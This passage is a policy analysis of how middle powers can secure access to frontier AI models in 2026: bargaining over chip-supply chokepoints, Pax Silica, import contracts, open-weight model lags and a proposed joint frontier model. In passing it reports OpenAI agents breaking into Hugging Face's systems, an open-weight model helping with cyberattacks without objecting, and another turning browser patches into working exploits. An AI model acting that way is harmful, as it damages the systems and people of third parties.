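Allies can lower the required chance of success by sharing the potential loss. If three countries make the threat together and split the loss equally, each risks 10 to gain 10, and the required chance falls to 50%. This assumes that all three can have the gain in full. That might be true of guaranteed access to a model, since Norway's use of the model need not reduce its value to Japan. If the allies were bargaining over a fixed number of chips, they would have to divide the gain as well as the loss, and the required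 chance would stay at 75%.

Suppose the three countries think they have a 65% chance of success. Each country's expected gain is 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10, or 3. If one country drops out, the other two bear 15 each, the chance of success they need to break even rises to 60%, and their expected gain falls to 1.25 each. If the defector also sells Washington what the others are withholding, and that reduces the chance of success to 40%, each remaining country can expect to lose 5.

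Sharing the cost is harder in practice than in the formula. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, Dutch companies and their suppliers would suffer most of the damage. The country's allies would have to compensate them, and the Dutch would want that money guaranteed in advance.

The threat also has to be believable. Once Washington has refused, stopping exports would do the Dutch the full harm and gain them little, except that other countries may take their next threat more seriously. American officials can work this out, and the more they doubt that the Dutch would act, the lower *p* becomes. Smaller threats are easier to believe. For example, a group of countries could threaten to delay some export licences until talks resumed. This would harm them less than a full embargo, but it would also put less pressure on Washington.

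### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Most of the countries that hold chokepoints have joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The seven countries that signed its declaration when it began in December 2025 were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). They include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Finland and Sweden, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Norway.

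The Netherlands did not formally sign the Pax Silica declaration until 23 June 2026, the same day as the EU, Germany and Greece, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, however, lists it among the first signatories. Taiwan attended the launch as a guest.

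France had been among the strongest European critics of Pax Silica. It described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. The French objected that closer ties to American suppliers would undermine the EU's effort to depend on them less. The European Commission, however, argued in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that cooperation would strengthen supply chains, create business for European companies and contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty.

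Jacob Helberg, the American official who created Pax Silica, presented it as an alternative to a United Nations plan that emphasises "digital sovereignty". He thinks this idea can lead countries to pay for inefficient copies of the same technology. Pax Silica is therefore unlikely to be much help to European governments that want their own cloud services or models.

The declaration is brief and general. In the text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, members agree to reduce excessive dependencies, respond together to unfair trade practices and cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding.

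The promise of access failed the first time it was tested. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had been members for six months when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users on 12 June. The EU signed eleven days later, with the order still in force. The declaration gave none of them a way to challenge the order.

The initiative's second declaration, which ten countries signed in San Francisco on 15 November, deals mainly with protection. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies and infrastructure that members should safeguard and proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains, regulation and security. Japan and South Korea signed, but the EU and the Netherlands, which holds the narrowest chokepoint, did not.

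The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some Indian commentators see Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints together. If so, the club would mostly use them against China. The United States wants its allies to restrict exports to China, and in principle they could ask for something valuable in return, such as guaranteed access to models. By promising cooperation in general terms, they may give up some of that bargaining power without getting much in return. But Pax Silica's text is non-binding, so each government can still refuse a particular request, and they have not given up much yet.

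Members do gain some protection from China, which has less power to punish them by withholding minerals if they develop other sources. That could even help them bargain with Washington, because a country that feels safer from China has less need to accept American terms. But CEPA's *Pax Silica*, a commentary, finds the members' commitments vague and the criteria for joining unclear. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reported in June that the group had produced only declarations of principle. The San Francisco text adds working groups but no obligations to deliver anything.

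The larger risk is that Washington will ask for exclusivity. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter from August, addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunities. Under the draft, a Pax Silica member cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target appears to be China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. Members that accepted such a condition could no longer pool their bargaining power outside the American group, which would be a bigger concession than any they have made so far.

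### Quiet dependence or open threats

Brookings advises middle powers not to use their supply-chain positions to apply pressure. American technology companies depend on equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea, which in turn depend on American processors and models. Brookings argues that this gives both sides a reason for restraint, and that open threats would provoke a confrontation the middle powers want to avoid. Liu similarly argues for small groups of countries that develop products together, so that each has a stake in the others' success. Her example is the optical components for advanced AI chips, for which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each supply a different part.

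Quiet dependence has not restrained Washington much. It did not prevent the order of June 2026 or the MATCH Act. The former officials Dylan interviewed knew that the United States relied on ASML but did not worry about what the Dutch might do. Dependence can hardly encourage restraint if the people making decisions do not think about it.

Open threats look worse, at least for a country acting alone. The Netherlands would risk its most valuable company, and Washington could retaliate, further reducing the chance of success. A threat would also speed up the search for substitutes, which would weaken the Dutch position in the next dispute. A threat makes more sense if several countries share the burden and choose a measure they can reverse quickly, but no group of middle powers has yet agreed to do this.

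Governments can still prepare for retaliation without threatening anyone. They could keep larger stocks of chips and spare parts, and agree in advance how to compensate a member that suffers retaliation. Both steps would make retaliation easier to bear, which lowers *C* in the calculation, and both are useful even if nobody makes a threat. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends a related approach, "managed dependence", for a country that relies heavily on an important technology and has little room for manoeuvre. Such a country should make it easier to switch suppliers instead of trying to copy the technology at home.

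An offer carries less risk than a threat, because if Washington turns down earlier deliveries or cheaper electricity, the country that offered them can sell to someone else. ASML has more orders than it can fill, so a place in its queue is valuable, though the Dutch government would need the company's agreement to promise one. The United Arab Emirates has already secured American data centres and access to advanced models by offering energy and capital.

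## Buying, replacing or jointly building frontier models

If a government has something to offer an AI developer, such as cheap electricity, the obvious thing to ask for in return is guaranteed access to the developer's models. A country can also try to rely less on the developer by running open-weight models or by building a frontier model with other countries. Open-weight models are usually free to download, while the best-known estimate of the cost of building a joint frontier model is $500 billion.

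### What an import agreement could contain

Most foreign organisations get frontier AI through ordinary API accounts and subscriptions. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, considers these too unreliable for a technology that a whole economy may depend on, because the developers are young companies that keep changing their prices and products. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with several developers. Under each agreement, the developer would supply the government directly and accept minimum terms for its contracts with local businesses. The country would also support some domestic models below the frontier as a reserve.

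Leicht separates three dangers, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Danger | What the importer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer raises prices or supplies a weaker model | Use software and data centres that work with several developers' models | All the suppliers may raise prices |
| The developer diverts computing power to other customers or to training | Buy from several developers, with data centres in different countries | A developer can claim a shortage beyond its control |
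| Access ends completely | Run the most sensitive work in secure domestic data centres and keep a weaker model in reserve | Everything else stops or gets worse |

The second danger is harder to insure against than an oil shortage, because a country can stockpile oil before a crisis but not a model's answers. Buying from several developers helps with the first two dangers but does little about the third if those developers are all American.

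Chatham House recommends different terms for each of its four strategies. A country that specialises would trade its speciality for guaranteed long-term access to a developer's models or computing power. One that aligns with the US or China would get a written guarantee of access that states the conditions for suspending it. Countries that share sovereignty would buy computing power together and adopt the same procurement rules. A country that hedges would set money aside, negotiate a replacement supplier in advance and insist that products from different suppliers work together.

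Japan already hedges to some extent. It uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, but also pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Arranging a replacement in advance would have been the most useful of these measures in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in one evening. But hedging requires staff who can make American, European and perhaps Chinese products work together, and many governments have few such people.

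### What a contract can guarantee

If Norway negotiated with an American developer, it could ask for 90 days' notice before the developer withdraws a model. It could reserve enough computing capacity for its public services at their busiest hours, and pay for it whether or not they use it. It could also require the developer to run the model in a data centre near Oslo, which would keep patient records in the country and make it harder for the developer to give the capacity to someone else.

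None of these terms would override a US export order. The developer would face criminal and civil penalties at home if it kept serving Norwegians, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier from providing a service when the law forbids it. Hosting the model in Norway would not help, because the developer would normally still control the weights, and US export rules can still apply to American software abroad. If Norway seized the data centre, it would have the chips but probably not a usable copy of the model.

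A contract could still reduce the damage by requiring the developer to apply for a licence immediately, keep older models running if the order allows it, and pay some of the cost of switching.

Leicht himself prefers "compute for access", which he explained to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, a week after the order. A country would help a developer build a large data centre quickly. In return, any model the developer put on general sale in the United States would also go on sale in the host country, a condition he calls access parity. He would have the country sign with the developer rather than the US government, because Washington tends to bring unrelated disputes into technology deals. A developer with billions invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby for its host countries when US officials considered restricting access.

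His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that lobbying would have much effect once Washington saw a security threat. Leicht replied, correctly, that the Fable order had not broken parity, since Americans had lost the model too. For the same reason, a parity clause would not have helped Norway during those weeks. It would also have made no difference on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned everywhere at once.

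The gaps between American and foreign access in 2026 mostly concerned restricted models. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and only they received Mythos 5.1. Leicht accepts that hosting a data centre gives a country less influence over these models. To get access, South Korean companies, for example, would have to pass American checks on their cybersecurity and ties to China. Meeting those standards in advance therefore probably matters more to defenders than offering a data centre site.

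### What governments have agreed with developers so far

Developers care most about how soon a data centre can open. The Carnegie Endowment calculated that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. Leicht estimates that a large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, and thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt in one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. Faster permits and grid connections may therefore do more than subsidies to attract developers.

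The existing deals are less encouraging. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Chatham House considers the concessions it won substantial, but Leicht thinks it was in no position to ask for much, because it already had difficulty persuading Washington to let it have the chips. The order of June 2026 made no exception for the UAE, whatever access it had negotiated.

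Norway also had a Stargate project, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over the expansion. Britain's wider technology agreement with the US government included data centres. According to Leicht, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025, and OpenAI then went back on its part of the plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Both cases suggest that a host country should make any promise of land or electricity conditional on the developer keeping its commitments.

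Other agreements serve narrower purposes. UK AISI's memorandum with Google DeepMind covers research, not the supply of models to British users. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 did not extend to the next version. In June 2026 Leicht knew of no hosting deal that guaranteed access on the same terms American customers get. He expected future deals to include one, though developers have little reason to offer such a guarantee unless the host insists.

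### What a four-month lag means

Open-weight models are the main substitute for closed models, and their usefulness depends on how far behind they are. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they lagged by four months on average. That lag amounted to 8 points on its index of model capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A lag in months is easier to judge when converted into the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If this length doubles every *D* months and open-weight models are *L* months behind, the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

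2^(*L*/*D*)

With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag gives a factor of 2, so the open-weight model can handle tasks half as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a factor of 1.74. The table applies the formula to a closed model that can handle a 12-hour task, roughly Mozilla's figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

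| Lag of the open-weight model | Task length if the frontier doubles every 4 months | Task length if it doubles every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.1 hours | 8.2 hours |
| 4 months | 6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 7 months | 3.6 hours | 5 hours |
| 9 months | 2.5 hours | 3.9 hours |

The difference would hardly matter to a tax office that uses AI to draft letters, since even 2.5 hours is far longer than it needs, but it might matter a great deal to a security team that wants a model to search a large program for flaws. The figures also assume steady progress. The gap could be much wider for a while after a sudden jump at the frontier.

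Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models in cyber skills than they do on average. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on the institute's simulated company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even when it was released.

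UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The institute also warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

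By December, the estimates differed more widely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, and notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a widely used index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

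These findings are compatible because a model can be only three months behind in time but far behind in points if the leader has just made a large advance. The nine-month gap is also a forecast, which assumes that tighter chip controls will hurt Chinese developers and that learning from American models' answers will become harder for them.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If so, an average lag of four months would be closer to eight. The analysis also cautions that private tests could overstate the lag, because testers may run open models through outside companies whose versions perform worse than the originals.

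### Chinese, American and European substitutes

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their low price is a large part of their appeal. UK AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A government can also run a downloaded model on its own machines so that no data goes back to China, though the model could still contain backdoors.

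The supply of future versions is uncertain. Leicht points out that Chinese developers might stop publishing their best models once other countries rely on them. American policy also affects the supply. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases because it can rent fewer advanced chips abroad. A Norwegian company that chose GLM to avoid depending on Washington could still get its next model late because of an American rule.

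Chinese models can nevertheless help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a defender who relies on an open-weight model should expect attackers to have one at least as good. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI and US CAISI jointly tested the later Kimi K3 and found that it helped with attacks without objecting. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

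Governments that refuse Chinese models can choose American open-weight ones, but these are less capable. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model Ergo at 177 days behind the frontier, almost three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, then when frontier models can complete 12-hour tasks, Kimi can complete tasks of about 7 hours and Ergo about 4.4. Washington could also restrict future American releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

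The French developer Mistral offers an alternative to American and Chinese models. In late 2026 it published the weights of its Large 4 model, which PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes as aimed partly at finance. Good results in finance would not show that Large 4 can find software flaws, and UK AISI's comparison provides no evidence of this either, because it covered only Chinese models. Mistral's main advantage for European governments is that they could expect to keep dealing with it during a dispute with Washington or Beijing.

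Leicht suggests that European allies could treat Mistral as a shared fallback, which might also give it enough income to survive. But he warns that governments that invest in a national developer may push hospitals and ministries to use its weaker products, and may put off import deals because they believe their own frontier model is coming. He says support for such companies should be modest and should not discriminate against imports. These limits would protect users, but a fallback that nobody uses in normal times may not work well in an emergency. A government could reduce this risk by moving a few services to Mistral's model for a week each year.

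### Proposals for a joint model

Supporters of a joint frontier model often cite CERN and Airbus as precedents, as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) does. But a project modelled on CERN would differ from one modelled on Airbus. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools scientists and equipment for research and has no product to sell, whereas Airbus had to build aircraft that airlines would buy instead of Boeing's.

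The club that ECFR proposes is closer to CERN. Its members, including the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, India, South Korea and Australia, would fund research on new approaches to AI, such as models that learn to act in the physical world. They would then share computing power. The EU would open its planned "gigafactories" to partners that paid a contribution and gave Europeans access to their own computers. Members would also offer AI to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products.

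ECFR hopes that a new approach could make frontier AI cheaper. Leicht doubts this, because searching for new approaches also takes a lot of computing power and the largest developers have introduced several. ECFR partly agrees, since it expects any new method to need large data centres eventually. The club could still produce useful research and better robots, but its members would be unwise to count on finding a cheaper way to build frontier models.

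*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes a plan closer to Airbus. A group of democracies would set up a private company that worked like an American AI developer, hired experienced engineers at very high pay and trained models with methods already known to work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. He called these figures educated guesses, and they are best read as an indication of scale.

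His ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first, because they still hope to do better through their own relations with Washington.

### Whether $500 billion is affordable

Spread over four years, the project's $500 billion budget comes to $125 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest nearly six times as much in 2026, about $725 billion, according to the Financial Times. Much of their spending goes on cloud services for other customers, so a project that trained and ran only its own models would not have to match it. Even so, the comparison explains why Brookings thinks scattered national projects worth a few billion dollars each will change little.

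The sum looks more manageable as a share of the members' GDP. The countries in Leicht's ideal group have a combined GDP of roughly $35 trillion, so the project would cost about 0.4% of that each year. Without Britain, Japan and South Korea, the share would be about 0.5%. Governments find amounts like these for defence when they feel threatened.

Existing plans are much smaller. If the smaller coalition split its costs in proportion to GDP, Canada would pay about $11 billion a year. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, values Canada's entire Sovereign AI Compute Strategy at £1.1 billion. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to attract money and 30 leading researchers.

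ECFR expected the EU's gigafactories to cost €20 billion and to hold up to 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if all seven possible sites in the July 2026 tender were built and filled, they would hold 700,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs, and other users would want many of the chips.

Leicht does not expect his plan to happen. He thinks no finance ministry would currently pay its share, because the project has no clear way to earn the money back and is exposed to American pressure. He proposes treating it like a warplane, which a government buys for security rather than profit. But an AI project is less visible to voters than a warplane, and it could take four years and $500 billion to produce a model that is still second-best. He also expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay, faster than governments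 are likely to reach agreement.

### Objections to building together

Chips are the most immediate obstacle. Three million chips is about 15% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, and Nvidia can barely meet existing demand. Nvidia might welcome another large customer, but the US government would have to allow the exports. Leicht says that officials who feared a jailbreak of Fable 5 would hardly want to supply chips for a foreign rival to it. He hopes that the members could use their control of lithography and memory to get the chips, or that Americans would not take the project seriously until it was too late to stop it. The second hope is weak because a project that needs $500 billion from several parliaments would attract attention from the start.

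The project would also need people who have trained frontier models, and most of them work for American companies. High pay might persuade some to move. They would then want AI coding agents, which now do much of the work at frontier developers, and the best agents are also American. Leicht suggests buying access as long as the developers will sell it, then switching to agents built on the project's own early models. Chinese open-weight agents could fill the gap, though he expects that to slow the work further.

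Members would also disagree over who controls the company. Leicht wants them to hand over their money on the first day, with no right to get it back if they leave. Each government would appoint one person to deal with the company, which would otherwise have as much freedom as possible. This might prevent 30 ministries from interfering in technical decisions, but parliaments would have little control over something that Leicht believes could become powerful enough to threaten states. Before paying, members would need to agree on who could use the model first, who would test it and who could stop a launch.

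Washington could also respond outside AI, through tariffs, intelligence sharing or support for Ukraine. Leicht offers no AI policy that would solve this problem. *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj's essay replying to Leicht, therefore proposes that the same countries first pool their supply-chain leverage and bargain for access to American models. If the group fell apart, its members would have lost far less than $500 billion. If it held together but failed to get access, they could use the same organisation to build a model.

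This order makes sense, but on Leicht's figures, a year of unsuccessful bargaining would add at least $200 billion to the cost of the model. A group that has just threatened American chip companies will also find it harder to buy 3 million chips from one of them.

Reed raised a cheaper possibility, an allied open-weight model deliberately kept a few months behind the frontier. Leicht objected that it would give terrorists each new capability after four months and undercut American companies. But Chinese developers already publish models about that far behind, so an allied one might add little to either problem. His other objections are stronger. A developer that works independently would spend almost as much as the leaders and still trail them. One that copies frontier models needs access to them, which Washington and the developers are making harder to get.

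### The case for deployment first

In their RUSI commentary, McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern would leave the race for the largest models to the United States and China. They argue that in most uses, from shipping to health care, a country gains more by putting a good model to work than by having a slightly better one. Some military uses are an exception, because a small advantage in speed can decide the outcome.

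One proposal is a partnership between Britain and Canada that other allies could join later. The two countries would fund ready-to-use defence products, buy AI together under common standards, test it together, try it in joint war games and exchange staff. Joint buying is the most relevant part here, because a single set of requirements from several governments would give a developer more reason to accept terms such as notice and reserved capacity.

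Leicht offers the best counter-argument. He thinks AI will tighten competition, so companies with slightly worse models will lose business to rivals abroad, as slow traders already do in financial markets. But he admits that a short lag may matter little for now. If a new material takes 24 months to reach production, finding it a few months earlier gives a company only a small lead. How much a lag matters therefore depends on how fast factories, laboratories and offices can act on a model's output. Most are slow at present, which favours RUSI's position.

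A country that puts deployment first still needs a supply of models. If it builds AI into every hospital, it has more to lose when access ends, so from the start it should choose systems that can switch models. Brookings would focus any joint effort on critical and regulated services, where control and reliability matter more than cost. An open-weight model on domestic hardware is also easiest to justify in those services. Leicht had similarly advised middle powers to own enough computing power to run crucial services at home and to stay out of the race to build models.

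### Matching the options to the three needs

For ordinary businesses and public services, the best arrangement is to combine imports and substitutes by buying from several developers and keeping an open-weight model ready to take over. The cost is modest, and a single government can start without waiting for a coalition.

Defenders need negotiated access to foreign models more than anyone else, because their substitutes are about half a year behind. An agreement for defender access should explicitly cover future versions, so that the country does not have to negotiate again with each release, as ENISA did after Mythos 5. Because the US government can still block delivery, defenders should also practise with the best open-weight model they are willing to trust.

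Substitutes or a joint model would do little for testers, who need the American models themselves. A hosting country could make pre-release testing a condition, alongside commercial access. None of the hosting deals described above is known to include such testing, but it would cost a developer less than reserving capacity for a whole economy.

A joint frontier model would give its members' defenders and businesses access that the US government could not cut off, though it could still withhold new chips. That is worth $500 billion only if frontier models become much more important than they are now and negotiated access keeps failing. The smaller steps, such as sharing data centres and keeping a common European fallback, are useful even if neither happens.

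## Why governments join a coalition, stay out or deal alone

Sharing tests, bargaining for access and building a model together would all require governments to keep their commitments even when the United States offers one of them a better deal. In 2026 middle powers signed joint statements on frontier AI, while several also pursued their own arrangements with the United States.

### From Davos to Évian

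In *Davos 2026*, a speech to the World Economic Forum in January, Canadian prime minister Carney (2026) argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a dominant country does so from weakness. It accepts what the other side offers and competes with its neighbours "to be the most accommodating". He preferred "variable geometry", meaning a different group of countries for each problem, to a single alliance. On AI, he said, Canada would work with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and the largest cloud companies.

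The G7 summit in Évian, France, opened on 15 June, three days after the US order that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let foreign countries or companies use restricted American models for cyber defence, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European demands. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had argued that it was also dangerous to deny allies the tools to protect their power and water networks.

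At a lunch on the last day, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, citing people who spoke to CNBC, that Carney agreed the United States could lead it. This was at most a partial reversal, because Canada would have been dealing with Washington alongside its allies. But the lunch produced no binding commitments. When Washington first relaxed its order nine days later, it restored access only to organisations in the United States.

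*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the G7 agreed in writing to share data and "impartial evaluations" and to develop common standards for assessing models. In Ottawa, the day before the lunch, an AI policy adviser was less impressed with progress since Davos. The adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada first needed a coalition behind it (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

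### The September call

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before launch and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
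3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first version had 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Canada, Australia, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India.

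Austria probably joined later, but France's endorsement is doubtful. Kosmo's *KI außer Kontrolle?* reports that Austria joined, which may be why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September. A press report two days later also listed France, but Kosmo had named France among the missing countries, and Chatham House still counted 20 countries and the EU in October.

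The leaders left most of the difficult questions open. They did not set the thresholds, establish an agency or create a mandatory testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026), and they did not promise to pass national laws making testing mandatory. Signing committed a government to very little, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of how many would stay together under American pressure.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). That would be faster, but it would offer little to Kenya, whose regulators have no comparable power over an American developer.

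A second statement, the Paris Call of 9 November, added companies but had fewer government signatories. According to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

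The promises are more specific than those in September. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers agreed to build ways to shut down their models, and that all signatories agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm that crosses borders. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

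### Britain, Canada and Norway

Chatham House called Britain "noticeably absent" from the September call but did not explain why. The day after the call was launched, the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI "at the heart of" Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" in seeking a single set of global principles and standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax" at the same assembly, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

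Burnham's speech suggests two possible reasons why Britain stayed out, though neither has been officially confirmed. A government that hopes to mediate between Washington and the signatories may prefer not to sign first. Britain may also have wanted to protect its ties with the United States. Burnham called Britain "America's closest ally" and announced that it was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure (Newsroom America's *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026)). Britain also took part in the Paris meeting in November but was not one of the six countries that signed.

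ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that Burnham's model for the G20 is the group's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so a US president who considers the problem a hoax can block any text. Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* adds that Britain will also have to persuade the companies, and that this will probably be harder.

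Canada has signed both statements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), the country's AI policy combines coalitions, domestic computing capacity and laws against specific harms. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called at Chatham House in October for like-minded countries to build and govern AI together. The Council's figures show why Canada wants partners. Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, more than six times what the Canadian government has committed to computing for the whole country.

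Norway has the most definite plan for following up the September call. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, with the safety of frontier models as its main priority. Of the eight countries in that group, all but Sweden and Lithuania signed the call at its launch. They already cooperate on subsea cables and cloud services, so shared incident reporting might be a realistic first step. But the region's ministers have yet to agree on what they will do about Norway's priority.

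### When it pays to stay

Suppose several countries form a coalition to bargain for access to frontier models. If they all stay in, each gets a benefit worth 5. Any of them can instead accept a separate deal with Washington worth 3. A country that stays while others leave gets 0, because the coalition collapses and Washington no longer needs to offer it anything. These numbers are invented, but their order is plausible.

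If *p* is the chance that the others hold, staying is worth 5*p* on average. A country should therefore stay only if 5*p* is greater than 3, which means *p* must be above 60%. If Washington raises its separate offer to 4, the required chance rises to 80%.

Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Every member would rather be in a lasting coalition than take a separate deal, but each may leave because it expects the others to. Washington can exploit this without matching what the coalition offers, by making one important member a good offer and letting the others hear about it. Setting a deadline would also help Washington, because a country that could still get the same deal after the coalition failed would lose nothing by waiting.

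Countries also differ in what they would have if the coalition failed. Let *c* be the value of a coalition that holds, *d* the value of a separate deal and *a* the value of being left alone. A country should stay if:

p > (d − a) / (c − a)

Britain probably has the best separate offer of the three cases. It shares intelligence with the United States and has usually tested American models early. With *d* at 4, it needs to be more than 80% sure of its partners. However, UK AISI lost early access for several weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a British minister should value the deal at less than 4. With a 25% chance that Washington withdraws the benefits, the deal is worth only 3 on average, and the required confidence in partners falls back to 60%.

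An EU member such as the Netherlands keeps the EU's market and the AI Act even if a wider coalition fails. If that fallback is worth 2 and a separate deal is still worth 3, joining the coalition is worthwhile with only a 33% chance of success. This makes EU members promising partners on anything the EU handles as a body, but the US can still approach them one at a time on export licences.

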